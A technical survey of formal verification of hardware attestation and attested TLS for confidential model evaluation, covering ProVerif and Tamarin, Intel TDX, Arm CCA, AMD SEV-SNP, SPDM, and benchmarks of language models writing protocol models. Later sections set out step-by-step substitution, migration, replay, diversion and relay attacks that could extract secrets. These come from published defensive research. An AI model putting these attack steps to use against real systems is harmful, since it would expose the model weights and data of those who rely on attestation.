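  [ Enclave_1(~sk), Out(<sign(<'meas', n>, ~ak), pk(~sk)>) ]
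```

The first line lists the rule's inputs: the attestation key, a message n from the network, and a fresh value sk. The last line lists its outputs: a message to the network and a fact Enclave_1 that stores sk for the enclave's next step. The middle line holds the action facts, which are Tamarin's equivalent of events. An exclamation mark makes a fact persistent, so rules can use it repeatedly. All other facts are linear and disappear when a rule uses them.

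Security properties are lemmas over the action facts. If the client's second rule carries the action SendW(W), the secrecy goal for W becomes:

```
lemma secrecy_of_W:
  "All W #i. SendW(W) @ #i ==> not (Ex #j. K(W) @ #j)"
```

Restrictions often serve as equality checks: a rule carries the action Eq(x, y), and a restriction removes traces in which x and y differ.

*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tamarin proves such a lemma. Tamarin assumes the opposite, here that the attacker knows W, and works backward to find how that could have happened, splitting the search into cases when there are several possible explanations. The lemma is true if every case ends in a contradiction, but if a case grows into a complete run, that run is an attack.

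In the example, the attacker can learn W only by decrypting the client's message, which requires the private key that matches pk. In the flawed protocol, the client accepts pk from the network without any check, so the attacker could have made the key itself, and this case leads to the substitution attack. In the repaired protocol, the client's rule also requires a signature over h(pk), and only Enclave_reply produces such signatures. The private key is then a fresh value that never leaves the enclave, which contradicts the requirement that the attacker know it.

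Tamarin's search steps neither add nor lose traces, so every attack it finds is a real run of the model. But the search may never end, because protocol verification is undecidable in general. When it stalls, the user can inspect the unfinished cases in Tamarin's graphical interface and choose the next step by hand. They can also prove a helper lemma first, or write a heuristic that ranks the possible steps.

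This help can take a lot of work. Cosler and colleagues cite an analysis that needed about 1,000 lines of Python to guide its proofs about 5G-AKA, the protocol that authenticates phones to 5G networks. An analysis of the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 took 12 person-months. Understanding the standard can take more work than the proofs. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took most of the effort on 5G-AKA, and that writing the model afterward was relatively quick.

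### Choosing between the tools

| | ProVerif | Tamarin |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable state | Counters and one-time steps can cause false attacks | Linear facts represent them directly |
| Loops | Handles unlimited copies of a process easily, but has trouble with loops that update a state | Rules can form loops, but proofs often need induction or a helper lemma |
| Diffie-Hellman | Usually only the equation (gˣ)ʸ = (gʸ)ˣ | Also products and inverses of exponents |
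| Automation | Fully automatic, with some help from annotations | Automatic for simpler models, otherwise guided by the user |
| Reported attack | May need checking | A real run of the model |

ProVerif models Diffie-Hellman with a single equation that lets honest parties agree on a key, so it would miss an attack that depends on other algebraic properties. ProVerif is more automated than Tamarin, which makes it better suited to large handshakes with many options, provided that the analysis does not depend much on changing state.

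A confidential evaluation needs both kinds of analysis. ProVerif suits the attested handshake, and researchers have already used it to find flaws there. Tamarin is the more natural choice for the evaluation as a whole, because the limit on the number of runs depends on a counter in the enclave. Analysts can also write a model in SAPIC+, a process language similar to ProVerif's, and translate it for either tool.

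### Checking the model

If the analyst had swapped two values in the ProVerif client and written (=n, =meas), the client would reject all genuine evidence. ProVerif would still correctly report that the attacker cannot obtain W, but the proof would be worthless because the client would never send W.

A reachability check catches this mistake. In ProVerif, the analyst adds `query event(Received(W))` to the repaired model. ProVerif tests the claim that this event never happens, so the desired result is "false". In Tamarin, the equivalent is a lemma marked `exists-trace`, which holds if at least one run satisfies it. Leonard (2025) gives an example for a small protocol, where the lemma holds if there is a run in which Alice sends a message and Bob receives it. Every participant's last step should have such a check.

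Events also have to be in the right place. If the client recorded Accept before checking the signature on the evidence, the attacker could trigger the event with an invalid signature, and the tool would report an attack that does not exist. The enclave must record Running before it sends the message that allows the client to accept, because otherwise agreement fails even in an honest run.

The analyst can also test the model by breaking the protocol on purpose. Removing h(pk) from the repaired example should bring back the substitution attack. If it does not, the attacker in the model is probably too weak, and the earlier proof cannot be trusted. Similarly, a model of an older version of a protocol should reproduce the published attacks on that version.

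Anyone who builds on an existing TLS model inherits its mistakes. The best-known ProVerif model is refTLS, which Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi published in 2017, before TLS 1.3 was final. Their paper covers draft 18 and the later model files cover draft 20, but the standard went through 28 drafts. Basin and colleagues describe a Tamarin model of draft 21, which revealed a weakness in authentication and influenced the final design.

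Sardar and colleagues tested whether the refTLS files derive keys as the standard requires. They wrote an automated comparison of the two key schedules, and only 3 of the 14 checks in their published trace succeeded. Each key depends on earlier ones, so a single mistake can cause many failures. They describe three issues. In one, the files omitted a derivation step that the standard applies to the handshake secret before using it to compute the main secret.

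Modelers sometimes leave out details to save computing time, but fixing all three issues here lengthened the run on ProVerif 2.05 only from 6 minutes 2 seconds to 6 minutes 32 seconds. The omission does not by itself imply an attack. However, the correlation property concerns particular keys in this schedule, so a proof of it should use the standard's derivation.

*LURK-T* (2025), which proposes a way to keep a TLS server's private key on a separate machine, reports another gap in the draft-18 model. The model sent the Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages unencrypted. After the researchers added encryption, ProVerif still proved the original properties.

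### How far AI systems help

AI can help write models and find proofs, but mistakes in these two tasks have different consequences. Tamarin can check every step of a proposed proof, so a bad suggestion only wastes time, but it cannot check whether a model describes the intended protocol.

In an early benchmark, language models did poorly at writing formal specifications. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 700 specifications in seven verifier languages. The best, Claude 3.5, scored 48.7 out of 100. When the models had to write a complete specification from a description, the best one produced something the verifier could analyze in only 15% of cases. When they had to translate a specification from one verifier's language to another, the highest rate was 17%, from Grok-3, and none of those translations gave the right verdict. The models did much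 better at filling gaps in an existing specification.

Language models have improved rapidly since then. In *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked language models to turn descriptions of 18 protocols into structured summaries. A person reviewed each summary, and software generated a Tamarin model from it. Tamarin accepted 1 of the 18 models produced with GPT-4o, even after 1,593 human corrections to the summaries. It accepted all 18 produced with GPT-5.5 after 12 corrections, and 14 of those gave the expected results.

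A model can produce the expected result without being faithful to the protocol. In GPT-5.5's model of EDHOC, a key-exchange protocol for small devices, a single process played both sides and verified a signature it had just made. The attacker could not interfere with that signature, yet the model counts among the 14 successes. The model of the remote-login protocol SSH also passed, although it treated values that the server had created as if they had come from its peer. The generated models differed from human-written ones most in the checks that participants make on incoming messages. A missing check is the kind of flaw that an analyst of attested TLS wants to find, so a person still has to compare the model with the specification.

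*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. The system takes a protocol description in ordinary prose, and one AI agent writes the rules while another writes the lemmas. A third uses Tamarin's results to choose which agent acts next. After each new rule, Tamarin checks that an honest run is still possible. The benchmark has 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, 38 of which contain a planted security flaw.

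| System | Planted flaws detected | Agreement with the verdicts on expert models |
|---|---|---|
| MASTA with Qwen 3.5-plus | 1.000 | 0.567 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 0.961 | 0.534 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 0.753 | 0.594 |

The second score gives less credit for a proof that is much shorter than the expert's, since the lemma may be true only because the protocol never completes a run in the model. The perfect detection score is less impressive than it looks, because a system gets credit if at least one of the lemmas that should fail does, and a lemma could fail for the wrong reason in a badly written model. The benchmark also includes only protocols that Tamarin can verify within ten minutes, which would probably exclude a detailed model of attested TLS. Stronger language models have appeared since these tests and would probably score higher.

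A translator that uses no AI can avoid some of these modeling errors. *AutoTam* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2026) introduces a small programming language for protocols. The same source file runs as software and translates into a Tamarin model, and the paper proves that properties that hold in every trace of the model also hold for the program. This proof assumes perfect cryptography and a correct translation of each built-in function.

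Tamarin verified AutoTam's model of a signed Diffie-Hellman exchange in about 3 seconds. It took 6 minutes to verify AutoTam's model of WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, and needed a handwritten helper lemma. Developers have to write the protocol in AutoTam's language, so the method is more useful for a new evaluation protocol than for an existing TLS library.

AI has reduced the human work of finding proofs more clearly. Cosler and colleagues trained a neural network to choose Tamarin's next step, using a method based on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for chess and Go. It learns from its own partial proofs of the protocol at hand, and Tamarin checks the finished proof. In this table, the standard search uses Tamarin's built-in heuristics without human guidance:

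| Protocol | Lemmas | Standard search | With the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | 85 | 43 | 73 |
| 5G-AKA | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| SPDM | 49 | 43 | 37 |

On WPA2, the neural network solved 73 lemmas, only two fewer than the heuristics that experts had spent months developing. For the WPA2 lemmas that both automatic methods solved, the network's proofs averaged 35 steps, compared with 904 for the other method. The searches on these large models took 4.5 to 20 hours.

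The method did poorly on SPDM, a protocol that hardware components use to authenticate each other, for two reasons. A single search step could take up to 90 minutes, so the method could explore little. It also struggles with exists-trace lemmas, and solved only 7 of the 18 for SPDM, while the standard search solved 15. Analysts use these lemmas to check that an honest run is possible, so they may still need the standard search or manual guidance there.

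## Modelling attestation on Intel TDX, Arm CCA and AMD SEV-SNP

In the toy protocol, the enclave signed its own evidence with the attestation key. On real platforms, several components share that work, and the host carries some of the messages between them. An analyst has to reconstruct the process from the manufacturers' documentation. The repository for CCC-Attestation's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Confidential Computing* gives this as the main difficulty, because Intel, Arm, AMD and IBM all describe their attestation protocols informally. Some of the documents are also vague, incomplete or out of date.

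### Intel TDX: from local report to quote

On TDX, the processor first authenticates the enclave's measurements with a secret key that stays inside the chip. This produces a local report, which only the same chip can check. A small Intel enclave called the quoting enclave then converts the report into signed evidence, called a quote, for distant parties. Sardar (2024), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA*, gives the full sequence of messages. In outline, it runs as follows:

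1. The verifier sends a nonce n. The enclave has a key pair with public half pk, and computes hash(pk ‖ n) as its report data.
2. The enclave requests a report from the TDX module, the Intel firmware that manages enclaves on the machine. The module hashes the enclave's measurements and passes the hash and the report data to the processor.
3. The processor adds a hash of facts about the platform and computes a MAC, a keyed checksum, over everything.
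4. The TDX module attaches the full measurements and returns the local report to the enclave.
5. The enclave gives the report to the host, which forwards it to the quoting enclave.
6. The quoting enclave has the processor check the MAC, and recomputes both hashes itself. If everything matches, it signs the contents with the attestation key.
7. The quote travels back through the host and the enclave to the verifier, which checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements.

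The host handles both the report and the quote, but any change it makes invalidates the MAC or the signature.

The quoting enclave generates the attestation key itself when the platform starts up, so something has to vouch for that key. The quoting enclave presents it, with a local report about itself, to another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave (PCE). The PCE checks the report and signs the new key with the platform's provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel certifies the PCK, which gives the verifier this chain to follow:

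> Intel's root key → Intel's processor certificate authority → PCK → attestation key → quote

The IETF's attester and verifier roles do not capture all of this. Sardar (2023) points out in *SoK* that the IETF architecture leaves local attestation out of scope, although Intel's design depends on it.

### Why the initialization phase matters

When Intel asked researchers for feedback on TDX, Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer (2021), in *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification*, responded with a ProVerif model of how the platform generates a quote. They checked that the attacker could not learn the secret keys, and that accepted quotes were authentic:

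> QuoteVerified(x) ⇒ CPUsentSMR(x, mac, tcbi)

Here x stands for the authenticated fields, including the report data and the two hashes. If someone accepts a quote with contents x, the processor must have issued a report with the same contents. The property is a form of non-injective agreement, so it does not rule out replay. In a talk on the study, Sardar and Fetzer (2022) listed freshness as future work, along with the PCE, the certificate chain and the verifier's own checks.

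Writing the model also exposed errors in Intel's documents, including a structure diagram with a missing field and names that were ambiguous or undefined. Engineers who interpret such documents differently could build software that checks different things.

The later study by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues covers TDX and Arm CCA, and includes two phases that come before the protocol: provisioning, in which the platform obtains its long-term keys and certificates, and initialization, in which it prepares its attestation keys, including the quoting enclave's. The researchers then tested Intel's claimed trusted computing base, the list of components that a TDX user had to trust, by giving the attacker control of everything not on it. ProVerif found violations of the integrity and freshness of the evidence and of the secrecy of the attestation keys.

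The likeliest culprit is the PCE, which does its work during initialization. If the attacker controls the component that certifies attestation keys, it can proceed as follows:

1. It generates an attestation key of its own.
2. It certifies that key with the genuine PCK.
3. It signs a quote that contains the expected measurement of f and whatever nonce the developer has just sent.

The developer would find every signature valid and send W to a machine that runs no enclave. A model of the protocol alone cannot represent this attack, because the model starts with a quoting enclave that already holds a certified key. It has no rule for certifying keys, so the attacker cannot interfere with that step. The proof then succeeds even if the list of trusted components omits the one that certifies keys.

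With a corrected list, ProVerif proved all three properties. The flaw was in Intel's description of TDX, not the chips, and Intel fixed it by updating its white paper. A wrong list can still cause harm, because a verifier may never check a component it does not know it relies on. CCC-Attestation adds that Intel published the new version at the old web address, so the earlier text disappeared. Anyone who relies on a proof should therefore keep a copy of the specification it is based on.

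### Arm CCA: two linked tokens

Arm CCA splits the evidence into two signed tokens. *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing* describes a platform attester for the machine and a realm attester for the enclave, which Arm calls a realm. The platform attester is a protected hardware module called HES. The realm attester is the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), firmware similar in role to Intel's TDX module.

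1. HES records the machine's boot state and the firmware that it has loaded.
2. The RMM obtains a realm attestation key (RAK). HES includes a hash of its public half in the platform token, and signs the token with the CCA platform attestation key (CPAK).
3. When the host creates an enclave, the RMM measures its initial contents. The enclave can add further measurements while it runs.
4. On request, the RMM puts these measurements and the verifier's challenge in the realm token, and signs it with the RAK.
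5. The verifier checks the platform token with the public CPAK, confirms that the hash in it matches the RAK, and then checks the realm token with the RAK.

Simplified, the two tokens are:

> platform token = sign(CPAK, hash(public RAK) ‖ platform state)
>
> realm token = sign(RAK, challenge ‖ public RAK ‖ realm measurements)

The hash of the RAK links the realm token to the platform token. Without it, a host could write its own realm token, sign it with its own key, and send it with a genuine platform token from an honest machine. This is the same substitution attack as in the toy protocol, and it has the same fix.

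Sardar calls CCA a composite attester because it combines evidence from two attesters, and TDX a layered one. Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Formal Verification of Attested TLS*, summarize the results for both platforms:

| Attester | Integrity | Freshness | Secrecy of keys | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, with Intel's claimed list | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
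| TDX, with the corrected list | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| CCA platform | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| CCA realm | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The CCA platform token probably fails the freshness test because it contains the hash of the RAK where a verifier's nonce would otherwise go. An old platform token may do little harm in practice. The fresh realm token shows that the RMM is using the RAK now, and if the RAK never survives a reboot, the platform token must describe the current boot. An evaluator should check that the chip does not keep the same RAK across reboots.

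Authentication fails in every row. The evidence shows that a genuine platform is running certain software, but not that the client has reached the enclave it intended to. The client needs another way to confirm this, which is one reason to combine attestation with TLS.

The CCA model also assumes that the verifier already has the right public CPAK. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so a verifier has to get that key from whoever made or supplied the chip, and the proof does not cover this step.

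### AMD SEV-SNP: reports from a secure processor

AMD uses a separate secure processor inside the main chip for attestation. In earlier versions of SEV, only the enclave's owner could attest it, and only at launch. In a confidential evaluation, either the developer or the evaluator would therefore have to take the other's word. Antonino and colleagues designed their protocol for these earlier versions and used Intel SGX enclaves to work around this limitation. With SEV-SNP, any third party can obtain evidence at any time.

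Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, describe the process, which comes to this:

1. At launch, the secure processor's firmware hashes each page of the enclave's initial memory into a running measurement. If the owner has supplied a signed expected value, the firmware refuses to start an enclave that does not match it.
2. The firmware generates a secret message key and places a copy in the enclave's memory. The two can now exchange encrypted messages through the host.
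3. The enclave requests a report and supplies a value for the `REPORT_DATA` field, such as hash(pk ‖ n).
4. The firmware puts this value in a report with the measurement, the enclave's policy, the chip's identifier and the firmware version. It signs the report and returns it to the enclave, which passes it on.

AMD supports two kinds of attestation key. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) comes from secrets unique to the chip, combined with the version numbers of its firmware. A chip with different firmware therefore has a different key, which lets a verifier reject signatures from unpatched machines. The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) comes from a seed that AMD keeps for a particular cloud provider, so the key is specific to the provider and not to one chip. Both lead to the same root:

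> AMD root key (ARK) → AMD signing key (ASK) → VCEK or VLEK → report

### The Tamarin model of SEV-SNP

Paradžik and colleagues asked whether an attacker could force the system into a bad state by issuing legitimate commands in an unexpected order. They modeled revision 1.55 of AMD's firmware interface, from September 2023, and consulted published source code where the specification was unclear. They chose Tamarin because an enclave's state changes constantly and its requests form loops.

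The model has 43 rules and covers launch, attestation, deriving keys for the enclave's own use, swapping memory to disk, and live migration, which moves a running enclave to another machine. The attacker controls the host, can launch any number of enclaves, and can steal many of the keys.

An enclave's software is both a program that runs and data that the firmware hashes, and Paradžik and colleagues know of no protocol verifier that can treat it as both. The same problem would arise in modelling the scoring program f. They wrote fixed rules for each kind of enclave and assigned each kind a constant measurement. The attacker in this model can steal secrets from an enclave but cannot modify its code.

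The hardest proof concerned the encryption between the enclave and the firmware. Each message needs a new counter value, because an attacker who sees two messages encrypted with the same key and counter can recover their contents. A host can swap an enclave to disk and bring it back any number of times, so it might try to restore an old copy whose counter is too low. The firmware prevents this by checking the restored copy against a stored checksum of the latest one. When Paradžik and colleagues removed this check from the model, Tamarin found the expected attack. With the check in place, Tamarin proved that honest participants never reuse a counter.

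The researchers analyzed 114 properties, of which 42 concerned security and most of the others were helper lemmas. The final run took about six hours. Tamarin proved all the secrecy and freshness properties, but five others failed, four on authentication and one on attestation. They had not expected any of these failures.

### How migration misleads a verifier

All five attacks exploit the same design choice. The encrypted messages between an enclave and its firmware do not specify a machine, and the message key moves with the enclave when it migrates. A host can therefore deliver a message from one machine on another. The attack on attestation works like this:

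1. An owner launches an enclave on machine A, with a policy that permits migration.
2. The enclave encrypts a request for a report, but the host holds the request back.
3. The host swaps the enclave out, and it migrates to machine B.
4. The host delivers the old request to B's firmware, which accepts it and signs a report with B's chip identifier and firmware version.
5. The owner concludes that the enclave requested the report on B, when it was on A at the time.

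Paradžik and colleagues found a simpler attack that would work even without this flaw. A host could run the enclave on a machine with vulnerable firmware and move it briefly to a patched machine whenever someone requests a report. In an evaluation, the evaluator would see up-to-date firmware and send T, unable to tell that the enclave then returned to a machine where the host could exploit a known bug.

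Migration depends on a helper enclave called a migration agent. AMD's specification makes the agent responsible for enforcing the migration policy but does not define the policy. When the researchers required both machines to have the same firmware version, the back-and-forth attack disappeared from the model. They recommend that AMD define the agent's duties and warn verifiers that the chip identifier and firmware version may be misleading when migration is enabled. Changing the message key after each migration would stop the other five attacks, but the firmware would have to alter the enclave's memory on arrival, and the researchers did not see how to do this without a reboot.

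The practical risk was uncertain when the paper appeared. Nobody had run the attacks on hardware, because no open-source hypervisor supported live migration for SEV-SNP. The researchers did not claim that deployed systems were vulnerable, but they disclosed the findings to AMD. They also proved weaker versions of the five properties. The weaker attestation property guarantees that an enclave on *some* genuine platform requested the report.

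A confidential evaluation can avoid the migration problem by staying on one machine, and it loses little by doing so. The attestation report includes the enclave's migration policy, so the developer and the evaluator can reject any enclave that permits migration. Tamarin proved the full authentication and integrity properties for enclaves with migration disabled.

### Attesting the GPU

Large models usually run on GPUs, and the processor's memory encryption does not protect W after the enclave copies it to another device. The enclave needs proof that it is connected to a genuine GPU with the right firmware, and it needs an encrypted link to that GPU. SPDM, the device-authentication protocol on which Tamarin's automatic searches did poorly, is designed to provide both. DMTF, an industry body, maintains the standard. Cremers, Dax and Naska describe it as a foundation for confidential computing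 on Intel TDX and on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 used in the Gemini pilot.

In SPDM, a requester contacts a responder, which here would be the enclave and the GPU:

1. The two agree on a protocol version, capabilities and algorithms.
2. The requester can ask for the responder's certificate and for its measurements, and includes a nonce. The responder returns the measurements, with a signature if the requester asks for one.
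3. The two establish session keys. They can authenticate with certificates, with public keys that they exchanged in advance, or with a symmetric key that they already share.

SPDM lets the manufacturer decide what a measurement contains. It might be a hash of the firmware or a list of version numbers, so the verifier still needs expected values from the GPU's manufacturer.

*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) is the first substantial analysis of the SPDM protocol and covers version 1.2.1. Until then, the only public security analysis was a three-page section in a white paper. Cremers and colleagues found that the protocol's states were more complex than those of TLS 1.3 and too much for Tamarin to handle at once. So they built four separate models, one for device attestation and one for each way of establishing keys, and proved the main security properties in each.

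They later built a single model of the whole protocol, with 71 rules, for *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024). They expected it to be secure, but Tamarin found a serious attack on the shared-key mode:

1. The attacker, who knows none of the secret keys, starts a session in certificate mode. It completes an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange with the responder, so both know the resulting keys.
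2. The attacker then sends the message that finishes a session in *shared-key* mode.
3. The responder accepts the message. It concludes that its partner has proved knowledge of the shared key, although the session never used that key.

None of the four earlier models could represent this attack, because each allowed only one mode and so could not switch between modes. The TDX proofs that started after initialization missed an attack for a similar reason. Cremers and colleagues carried out the SPDM attack against the official reference software, and DMTF recorded it as a critical vulnerability, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Both the standard and the software now include a fix. Cremers and colleagues proved that the fixed version provides authentication in all modes, keeps handshake keys secret and keeps measurements unaltered.

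The attack would probably not have let a fake GPU fool an enclave, since it deceives the responder (the GPU) about the requester (the enclave). A host could have used it to pose as the enclave to a GPU that supported both modes. The proof of the repaired protocol applies only to devices that implement the repair. According to AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023), Nvidia and the software company AdaCore built a library for Nvidia firmware from a subset of SPDM 1.1.0, an earlier version than either analysis covers. An evaluator should ask which version and modes the GPU supports.

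### Joining the evidence from CPU and GPU

The CPU's evidence is verified through a certificate chain that ends at Intel, AMD or another chip supplier, and the GPU's through one that ends at Nvidia. Both can be valid, yet the enclave may not be using the attested GPU. Even if a remote verifier sends the same nonce to both devices, the host could return evidence from the right enclave and from an unmodified GPU in another machine, while the enclave sends W to a GPU with altered firmware.

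One solution is for the enclave to verify the GPU. Its software would run SPDM, check the GPU's certificate and measurements, and refuse to load W if any check failed. The CPU's evidence contains a measurement of that software, so a remote party who has read the code knows that the enclave makes these checks. This fits the running example well, because the developer and the evaluator already have to approve f. They would need to approve the GPU-checking code and its list of acceptable firmware in the same way.

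A remote party that wants to inspect the GPU's evidence directly needs a link between that evidence and the CPU's, similar to the one in CCA. The enclave could put a hash of the GPU's evidence in its report data, along with the nonce and pk. It would also have to confirm that this evidence came from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted connection. In a formal model, this would be another correlation property: if the verifier and the enclave agree on the GPU evidence, they must also agree on the key that protects W on its way to the GPU. The SPDM analyses do not include the CPU's evidence, and the CPU analyses do not include a GPU, so neither group proves this property.

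### What the models assume about firmware and hardware

All these models assume that the firmware follows its specification. This is a substantial assumption: Sardar cites a review in which Google found ten bugs in TDX. Other researchers have begun to verify the firmware. SoS-VO's *The First Formal Verification of a Prototype of Arm CCA Firmware* reports on work by Columbia University and Arm, and *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) applies similar methods to the TDX module. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) covers the confidentiality and integrity of TDX memory, which the attestation models assume. The models also omit side channels, although an analyst can represent their effects by giving the attacker a stolen key.

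The versions and omissions matter to anyone who wants to reuse these proofs:

| Study | Tool | Specification | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, 2021 | ProVerif | Intel's 2020 documents | PCE, certificate chain, verifier's checks, freshness |
| TDX, 2024 | ProVerif | TDX module specification of June 2022; PCK certificate specification 1.5 | Side channels, flaws in cryptography |
| CCA, 2024 | ProVerif | System architecture A.d; RMM specification 1.0-eac2 | Side channels, flaws in cryptography, how the verifier obtains the CPAK |
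| SEV-SNP, 2024 | Tamarin | Firmware interface revision 1.55 | VLEK, firmware updates, more than two migrations per enclave, details of memory protection |
| SPDM, 2023 | Tamarin | Version 1.2.1 | Interactions between modes, unsigned measurements |
| SPDM, 2024 | Tamarin | Version 1.2 | Flaws in cryptography, the CPU's evidence |

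## Testing attested TLS for replay, diversion and relay attacks

A client cannot tell from attestation evidence alone whether it has reached the right enclave, and designers of attested TLS expected the handshake to confirm this. Two ProVerif studies published in 2026 found that in several designs it does not, and that a client may send its secrets directly to an attacker.

In the attacks below, the client is the developer, who is about to send W. The same attacks would work on an evaluator about to send T.

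### Replay against RA-TLS

The evidence in Intel's RA-TLS has no nonce:

> evidence = sign(attestation key, hash(pk) ‖ state)

The enclave obtains this evidence once and presents it to every client. Sardar (2025) lists the lack of fresh evidence for each session as a general limitation of pre-handshake attestation. An attacker can exploit it as follows:

1. The enclave generates a session signing key, and the chip signs evidence containing the hash of the public half, pk.
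2. The attacker steals the private half. Some time later, the enclave shuts down.
3. The developer tries to connect. The attacker intercepts the ClientHello and answers with its own key share, followed by pk and the old evidence.
4. The attacker signs CertificateVerify with the stolen key and sends a correct Finished message.
5. The developer finds valid signatures, the expected measurement and a matching hash of pk, and sends W.

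The enclave no longer exists and the attacker can decrypt W, but the developer believes that an enclave at the other end is running f. The attacker can use the stolen key for as long as clients accept the old measurement and firmware versions. Even when nobody has stolen a key, old evidence can mislead a client about the platform's current state.

A nonce from the client prevents this replay. For the replay to work, the chip would have to sign the new nonce together with the hash of the old pk, but the enclave that used pk is gone, and a new enclave running f would generate a new key.

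### Diversion against TLS-a

The IETF draft TLS-a (draft-fossati-tls-attestation) adds such a nonce. But it shares another weakness with RA-TLS. Both send evidence in place of the certificate that would normally identify the server.

Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS Protocols for Confidential Computing*, models an infrastructure provider with a physical machine that has its own identity. The client has a trust store of public attestation keys. If the store contains keys for many machines, a valid signature does not show that the client has reached the right one:

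1. The developer tries to connect to machine A, and sends a ClientHello with a nonce n and a key share gˣ.
2. The attacker, who controls the network, delivers the message to machine B, which runs f in a genuine enclave somewhere else.
3. B's enclave replies with its own key share and with evidence from B's attestation key. The evidence covers n, the hash of the enclave's public key, and the measurement of f.
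4. B's enclave signs CertificateVerify and sends Finished. Nobody has altered a message, so every check succeeds.
5. The developer's trust store accepts B's attestation key, and the developer sends W.

The developer now believes that W is on machine A. The attack also works against RA-TLS. In a 2025 talk, Sardar distinguishes diversion within a data center from diversion to another data center.

If B is sound, the attacker does not learn W, but W is now on a machine the developer did not choose, perhaps under another operator or in another country. If the attacker has compromised B, it can get W. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could break the security of all attested TLS connections. A developer therefore gains little by choosing a well-guarded data center, because an attacker can divert the connection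 to the weakest machine the client would accept.

In ordinary TLS 1.3, the client checks the server's certified long-term identity during the handshake. Attestation aims instead to provide unaltered, fresh evidence linked to a session signing key. Sardar and colleagues attribute the flaw to RA-TLS and TLS-a replacing the TLS goals with the attestation goals when they should have kept both. As a result, neither authenticates the server, and RA-TLS also fails to provide fresh evidence.

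Which machine the client reaches matters if any accepted machine is compromised. It can also matter in a confidential evaluation, where the parties may have agreed on a particular host because they trust its physical security. A cloud operator might reply that attestation is meant to make machines interchangeable, but they are interchangeable only if all of them protect their enclaves equally well.

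### Relay against intra-handshake designs

After a diversion, the client at least shares its connection keys with a genuine enclave. After a relay attack, it shares them with the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe two versions. The simpler one works if the client's nonce is the only binder in the evidence:

1. The developer sends a ClientHello with a nonce n and a key share gˣ.
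2. The attacker intercepts it and opens its own connection to a genuine enclave, with the same n but a different key share, gᵃ.
3. The enclave returns evidence containing n. The attacker can decrypt this reply because the connection is its own.
4. The attacker answers the developer with a key share gᵇ, the enclave's evidence and a public key of its own. It signs CertificateVerify with the matching private key.
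5. The developer finds that the evidence is genuine and fresh, and sends W under keys derived from gˣᵇ, which the attacker can compute.

The attacker does not need to steal any key. This is the same substitution attack as on the toy protocol, but with a full TLS handshake.

Adding the hash of the enclave's public key to the evidence makes the attack harder. The attacker must now present the enclave's pk to the developer, together with a CertificateVerify signature that matches it. The enclave's own signature is no use, because it covers the enclave's handshake with the attacker. But an attacker who has stolen the session signing key can still succeed:

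1. The attacker relays n to the enclave as before, and receives pk and evidence that covers both n and the hash of pk.
2. It sends the developer its own key share gᵇ, with the enclave's pk and evidence.
3. It signs the transcript of its handshake with the developer, using the stolen key.
4. The developer accepts, and sends W to the attacker.

In both versions, the developer believes that the enclave described in the evidence is at the other end of the connection. But the developer and the enclave associate the same evidence with different secrets, gˣᵇ and gᵃʸ respectively, so the correlation property fails.

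| Attack | Evidence | Who shares the connection keys with the client | Stolen session signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Genuine but old | The attacker | Needed to take over the connection |
| Diversion | Fresh, from the wrong machine | An enclave on that machine | Not needed |
| Relay | Fresh, from a genuine enclave | The attacker | Needed only if the evidence covers pk |

### Seven binders and three levels

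Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented their relay study at the ESORICS conference in September 2026. They started from a ProVerif model of TLS-a in which they had already fixed the diversion attack, to show that relay attacks would still be possible after that fix. The binder is a single parameter in the client and server processes, so an analyst can test a new binder by changing that parameter. The model covers only Diffie-Hellman handshakes.

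They tested seven binders against the three levels of the correlation property (shared secret, handshake key and application key). Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful*, give these results:

| No. | Binder | Known use | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier specification | None |
| 2 | Client's attestation nonce | None | None |
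| 3 | Early exporter | None | 1 |
| 4 | Server's public key | None | None |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | None | 1 |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, the Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype, Meta's updated specification | None |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of TLS-a | 1 |

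The TLS nonce is the random value in every ClientHello, and the attestation nonce is a separate value for the evidence. The early exporter is like the ordinary exporter but depends only on the ClientHello. In the handshakes studied here, it contains no secret, so anyone who sees the ClientHello can compute it.

The "known use" column covers only intra-handshake designs. RA-TLS obtains its evidence before the handshake, but it uses only the server's public key as its binder, as in row 4. The consortium's prototype implements TLS-a with the binder in row 6. Neither binder reaches any of the three levels.

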